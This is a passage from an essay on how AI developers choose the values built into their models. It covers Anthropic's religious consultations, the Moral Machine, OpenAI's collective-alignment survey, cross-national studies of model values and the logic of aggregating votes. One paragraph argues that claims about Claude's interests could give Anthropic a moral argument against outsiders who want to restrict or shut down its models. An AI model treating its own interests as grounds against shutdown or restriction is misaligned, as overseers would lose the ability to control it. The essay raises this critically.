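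The evidence is difficult to interpret. Staff told Cootsona's group that Claude sometimes becomes despondent and writes things like "I am broken. I cannot fix this." A model trained on human writing could produce such sentences without feeling anything. Olah's evidence is stronger because it comes from inside the network, but the network also learned its internal states from human writing.

The pope's other concern was power. *Magnifica Humanitas* calls for AI to be "disarmed", by which he means freed from the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". He also objects to anyone imposing algorithmic power from above, opaquely and unilaterally. Anthropic's meetings partly meet this objection, as does its decision to publish the constitution for anyone to read and reuse. But the company still chooses the guests, writes the text and decides what to do with their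 advice.

Catholic teaching also comes from a small group of men, and the pope didn't put his encyclical to a vote, but Catholics know whose teaching it is and can reject it. A patient who talks to a hospital's AI assistant may not know which company trained it, let alone what its constitution says.

The two disagreements are also connected. Dias writes that Anthropic seemed to some participants quite concerned with protecting Claude. If a model can be wronged, somebody has to speak for its interests, and the obvious candidate would be the company that made it. This would give Anthropic a new kind of authority and a moral argument against outsiders who wanted to restrict or shut down its models. Claude may still have interests, but Anthropic's stake in the question is a reason for others to investigate it too.

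### Who picked the guests

Cootsona got his invitation by email, and Green got his through a friend of a friend after Anthropic had asked for suggestions. Many of the guests who have spoken publicly already worked with technology. Navon had been a computer engineer, Green teaches technology ethics, Cootsona's organisation advises technology companies, and McGuire works in Silicon Valley. Journalists may have found such people more easily. But if they are typical, Anthropic was hearing from the members of each tradition who were most familiar with the technology industry. They could follow a talk on neural networks and quickly see its flaws, but they were probably less likely than a village imam to ask whether anyone should be building Claude at all.

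One guest at the consultations, an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, can speak for his church in a way that Navon can't speak for Judaism. The organisers of the Rome Call mostly wanted office-holders like him, because their signatures carry more weight. However, an office-holder would find it hard to admit in public that a Buddhist had changed his mind. A scholar is freer to learn and to criticise, but can commit only herself. The Rome Call therefore mainly produced signatures, while the consultations mainly produced ideas.

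Anthropic could reply that some selection is unavoidable. No one is elected to represent Judaism as a whole, and a random sample of the world's Hindus would include many people with no interest in training a language model. A group of three thousand would also be too large for the kind of conversation that thirty people can have. These points are true, and a critic who rejected every selected group would rule out dialogue altogether.

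Anthropic has to choose whom to consult, but some ways of choosing are better than others. It could name the groups it consulted, with their permission, and explain how it found them. It could let religious institutions nominate some of the guests and also invite people those institutions would never nominate, such as a woman who has refused an arranged marriage or a Catholic theologian who has fallen out with her bishop. It could also hold meetings in languages other than English and in places where people have never met anyone from an AI company.

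How much this matters depends on what the company wants to claim. If it only wants ideas, one well-read scholar may be enough, as McRae was for Vallor, and the scholar need not represent anyone. If it wants to say that the world's traditions have helped to shape Claude, their members can reasonably ask who spoke for them and what that person said. For example, if the next version of the constitution includes a passage on what people owe their communities, as Kadous would like, a young Muslim who has had to leave her community will want to know whether anyone like her was consulted.

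## Asking the public instead of the traditions: surveys and averages

A young Muslim who has left her community is unlikely to be invited to a religious consultation, but in a survey her answers can count as much as an imam's. Some researchers, and at least one AI company, have therefore looked for norms by asking large numbers of people what a machine should do and combining the replies. This avoids Sen's complaint that dialogues make clerics the spokesmen for people who disagree with them. But the organisers still have to decide whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers.

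### Forty million decisions about a car

The largest attempt, now mainly of historical interest, was the Moral Machine, an online game about a self-driving car that can't avoid killing someone. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere launched it in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each session, players saw thirteen crashes and chose between two outcomes for each. The game varied nine factors, including how many people would die, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally.

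Worldwide, the three strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one. Awad and colleagues sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 players into three clusters. The Western cluster covers North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster groups Japan and Taiwan with Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster groups Latin America with France and some places France once ruled. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster. Southern players had a weaker preference than others for sparing people over pets, and a stronger one for sparing women.

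Awad and colleagues think the clusters broadly follow cultural and geographical closeness. The clusters match Huntington's civilisations rather badly, since he separated the Confucian, Japanese and Islamic worlds and would probably not have grouped France with Brazil.

The players were volunteers, so they were probably younger and keener on technology than the general public, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word. A more serious objection is that the game forced a choice. Someone who thinks a car should ignore people's ages could not express that view, and could only click at random or follow some other rule, such as never swerving. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later offered people a third option, treating the two sides equally, most of them chose it.

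A German government commission had already said in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this rule conflicts with players' preferences, and they don't claim that the public's view must prevail. That claim would be hard to defend, because players also tended to spare executives over homeless people, and a carmaker who treated the results as instructions would have to build in that preference too. The game also told players exactly who would die, which a real car can't determine.

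### Seven kinds of cooperation

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for agreement about more ordinary conduct, and used existing records instead of a poll. They searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies, from the Maasai to Highland Scots, for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperation:

- helping family
- helping one's group
- returning favours
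- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed goods fairly
- respecting property.

"Is It Good to Cooperate?", a 2019 study of ethnographic records from 60 societies, found 962 moral judgements of cooperative behaviour, such as helping kin and respecting other people's property, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of Pacific islands, where a man who stole openly could win admiration for showing that he feared nobody.

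This is good evidence against the view that moralities have nothing in common, but it is easy to overstate. On average, a society's records contained praise for only 4.4 of the seven. Respect for property appeared in 54 societies and fair division in nine. Curry and colleagues attributed much of this to gaps in the records, which seems reasonable, since they found more of the seven where the records were longer. In a comment published with the article, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people also moralise about things that have little to do with cooperation, such as sex and the treatment of the dead.

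For anyone writing rules for an AI system, the more important finding is that societies seemed to rank the seven differently, with family ahead of group in some and behind it in others. Curry and colleagues could offer this only as an impression. The children who want to hide their mother's diagnosis can appeal to helping family, but so can a relative who thinks that families owe each other the truth. Truth-telling isn't on the list, and Curry and colleagues leave it for later work.

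### A thousand people and OpenAI's rules

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI tried to turn public opinion into instructions for a model. It recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, the company's written guidelines, and the researchers looked for places where its rankings differed from the participants'.

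The model and the people surveyed agreed about 80% of the time. If that figure refers to pairs of answers, random choice would produce 50% agreement. OpenAI also concedes that the model had learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it read the Spec and may explain some of the agreement. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

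The resulting changes were modest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It declined to allow political content tailored to particular audiences and put off a decision on erotica for adults.

OpenAI had a fair reason for caution, because participants ranked the answers to each prompt in isolation and may not have considered what would happen if a campaign used the same feature on millions of voters. But the company decided which of the public's preferences to adopt, and it didn't check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they meant. The sample outside the United States also averaged fewer than 40 people per country, far too few to show what Kenyans or Indians think.

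### Differences within countries

Three recent studies suggest that most of the differences relevant to adapting AI to different cultures are not between countries, although people who plan such adaptation usually assume they are.

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, tested the eleven principles that Jobin and her colleagues had found in published guidelines. They asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between imaginary AI systems for medicine, banking or education. Each system came with four of the principles, and each person made eleven choices. The researchers used these choices to work out how much each principle mattered to people. Privacy mattered most, followed by fairness and transparency, while sustainability and solidarity mattered least. Solidarity, the principle closest to ubuntu, had also been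 rare in the guidelines, so these users shared the priorities of the people who write guidelines, but the survey did not include any African country.

China differed most from the rest. Privacy counted only about a third as much there as in the whole sample, and fairness and transparency came first. This gives some support to a belief that the Cambridge and Beijing scholars had wanted to correct, that Chinese people care less about privacy. However, Carroll and colleagues used a different website to recruit their Chinese participants, who were on average nearly ten years younger than the Americans.

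Carroll and colleagues then grouped people by their pattern of choices, ignoring nationality. Four groups fitted the data better than country and type of system did. The largest, 47% of participants, hardly cared which principles a system followed, except that somebody should be responsible for it. Another 32% gave moderate weight to nearly everything, 13% cared mostly about privacy, and 8% mostly about avoiding harm. The comparison somewhat favours these groups, because groups drawn from people's choices will usually describe those choices better than groups drawn beforehand. Chinese participants were also more likely than others to fall into the largest group, but a developer who built one assistant for China and another for Australia would still misjudge many people in both countries.

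*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used much better samples, with 15,000 people nationally representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The participants chose between answers to everyday requests. The answers varied along two scales, one from religion and tradition to secular reasoning and the other from security to self-expression. In all five countries, people's choices spread widely around the middle of these scales. The researchers, most of them at Meta, then put the same requests to 21 models. The models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of the human scores.

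In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, 47 survey questions about values and opinions. They compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, and scored each person's agreement with each model from 0 to 1. Scores were higher among richer, better educated and less religious people. Swedes scored highest and Bulgarians lowest, 0.09 apart. Among religious groups, Muslims scored lowest, 0.05 below Protestants.

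A person's country accounted for between 7% and 28% of the variation in these scores, depending on the model, and the rest was variation among people in the same country. Fifteen facts about each person, such as income, education and religion, explained roughly as much as country did. Even combined with country, they left more than half of the variation unexplained.

Two people who disagree with a model in opposite directions can get the same score, so the study doesn't directly measure how much people differ from each other. Europeans are also a fairly narrow sample, and the gap between Sweden and Nigeria would probably be larger than the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria. The results also depend on the questions. When Wightman and colleagues used only 21 questions about personal values, such as how much someone cares about tradition, country explained much less for most of the models. The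 Moral Machine's clusters compared national averages, so they could not show how much people within a country differ.

### Altman's weighted average

In September 2025 the broadcaster Tucker Carlson pressed Sam Altman on who had decided what ChatGPT treats as right and wrong. Altman replied that it should reflect the "weighted average or whatever of humanity's moral view" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He was improvising and had just hesitated over the word "average", so it would be unfair to treat this as a finished theory. But *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to 'love humanity'* (Confino, 2024) had already reported a similar idea of his, using AI to poll billions of people about their values.

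The proposal is attractive because everybody's views count. Altman offered it as an alternative to imposing his own views, although Fortune (2025) reported that he and OpenAI's board have the final say on the Model Spec.

But somebody has to choose the weights. Altman spoke of reflecting the company's users for now and humanity eventually. Reflecting only users would give no weight to a farmer in Mali who has never used ChatGPT.

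A poll can also miss views it gives people no chance to express. Developers usually learn what people prefer by showing them several answers from a model and asking which is best. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four answers generated in the usual way included a traditional one only 15% of the time. If a grieving woman would like to hear about God but sees four secular answers, she will choose one and seem to prefer secular comfort. Telling the model to write four answers representing diverse values raised the figure to 60%. OpenAI's researchers had taken a similar precaution by generating answers that covered a range of opinions.

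Carlson asked Altman whether he would accept an AI that was against gay marriage, as most Africans are. Altman answered that users should be free to hold that belief, and that the AI shouldn't call them immoral for it. He added that some of his own moral views would probably seem problematic to the average African, and that he should be free to hold them too. This is a good defence of toleration, but it differs from averaging people's views, because an averaged ChatGPT would take the same position on gay marriage with every user, whichever position that was.

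Averages work well for some questions but not others. If one community wants doctors to spread bad news over two days and another wants six, four might suit both. But if half of humanity wants doctors to tell a dying woman everything and the other half wants them to tell her nothing, the midpoint is to tell her half the truth, which neither group wants.

### Three communities vote

Averaging also has a logical problem, which would remain even if a company surveyed everyone perfectly. Suppose a hospital lets three communities of equal size vote on how its assistant should handle a terminal diagnosis. They vote on three statements:

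- P: the patient, not the family, decides what the patient hears.
- Q: whoever decides should hear everything.
- R: the assistant should tell the patient everything.

All three communities agree that R holds exactly when P and Q both hold.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| First community | yes | yes | yes |
| Second community | yes | no | no |
| Third community | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

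Each community's view is consistent. The second thinks the patient decides but can do so without hearing everything. The third thinks the family decides, so the family should hear everything. But the majority view contradicts itself. When the woman asks whether her illness is serious, the assistant's rules are that she decides, that whoever decides should hear everything, and that the assistant should not tell her everything.

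Giving the communities different weights removes the contradiction only if one of them has at least half of the total weight. The majority rejects R unless the first community has that much, and it accepts both P and Q unless the second or third does. A community with more than half of the weight decides every question by itself.

Altman could reply that he meant an average, not a vote. Support is 67% for P, 67% for Q and 33% for R, and those numbers don't contradict each other. But the assistant can't act on a percentage. It either tells the woman everything or it doesn't, and if support above half counts as a yes and anything less as a no, the contradiction returns.

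In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. They considered methods that meet three conditions:

1. The method works for any combination of views, as long as each voter is consistent.
2. It counts every voter equally.
3. It decides each statement only by the votes on that statement, and by the same standard for all of them.

They showed that no such method can guarantee a full and consistent set of answers when statements are linked as P, Q and R are.

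The hospital's vote shows why. Any method of this kind needs a rule for whether two votes out of three are enough to accept a statement. P, Q and the opposite of R each have two votes. If two are enough, the assistant accepts all three, which is the contradiction in the table. If two aren't enough, the assistant has to reject both P and the opposite of R. It then accepts R without P, although R requires P.

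### Ways out and what they cost

A developer can avoid this result only by accepting another drawback. One option is to let the communities vote on the reasons, P and Q, and derive the answer from those votes. The assistant would then tell the woman everything, although two of the three communities oppose that. This method also rewards tactical voting, because the second community believes P but could vote against it to block the outcome it dislikes.

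The hospital could instead hold a vote only on R. The assistant would not tell the woman everything, and this time a majority would support what it did. But the communities would not have agreed on any reasons, so the vote wouldn't help when she asks to read her own scan results. The modest agreements between judges that Sunstein describes have the same weakness.

Requiring unanimity avoids contradiction because almost no statement would pass, and none of the three would. The woman would still get a reply, but it would depend on whatever the developer had already trained into the model. Letting one community or a company's board break the deadlock would produce clear and consistent rules, but it would bring back the unaccountable power criticised in the fairness argument.

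The communities could also talk before they vote. Under List and Pettit's first condition, a method must handle any combination of views, but discussion may remove the combinations that make the majority inconsistent. Suppose the first community persuades the second that a patient can't really decide without the facts. The second then accepts Q, and therefore R, and the majority becomes consistent. So even a perfect poll wouldn't make dialogue unnecessary, although dialogue takes time and may fail, and a large community may pressure a small one instead of persuading it.

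Companies seem to prefer to stop combining the answers and let the assistant's behaviour vary. Altman told Carlson he could imagine ChatGPT presenting assisted dying to a terminally ill adult as one of the options where the law allows it. OpenAI has raised the possibility of several defaults reflecting different value systems, and Leibo and colleagues' community customisation is a similar idea. Each of the three communities would get an assistant that followed its own votes, so nobody would have to reconcile one community's votes with another's.

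If conduct varies by place, the local majority decides it, and judging by the European figures, many people would disagree with their own country's version. A woman in the third community who wanted to know her diagnosis would be worse off than under a single rule that protected her.

Varying by user still settles the question that divided the communities, though it sounds more respectful. Following the patient's settings means accepting P, while following those of the daughter who opened the account means rejecting it. Some decisions also affect people who aren't users, such as pedestrians, who would have no say if a car's passengers chose whom it should spare.

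Current models already vary, though not in ways anybody chose. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the position a model treats as politically neutral shifts with the language of the question. No language has a fixed lean, and the gap between two languages can reverse between topics. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, writing in the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, but didn't change GPT-5.4's. A family that switched from English to Hindi halfway through a conversation could therefore get different advice by accident.

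Building models locally may not fix this either. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared Chinese and American models with survey respondents from both countries and concluded that American values persist in the Chinese models.

The hospital's best choice is probably to let the assistant's conduct vary by patient, have it ask each patient early what she wants to hear, and admit that this means accepting P. The third community loses that vote, but any of its members who want their families to decide can still say so when the assistant asks.
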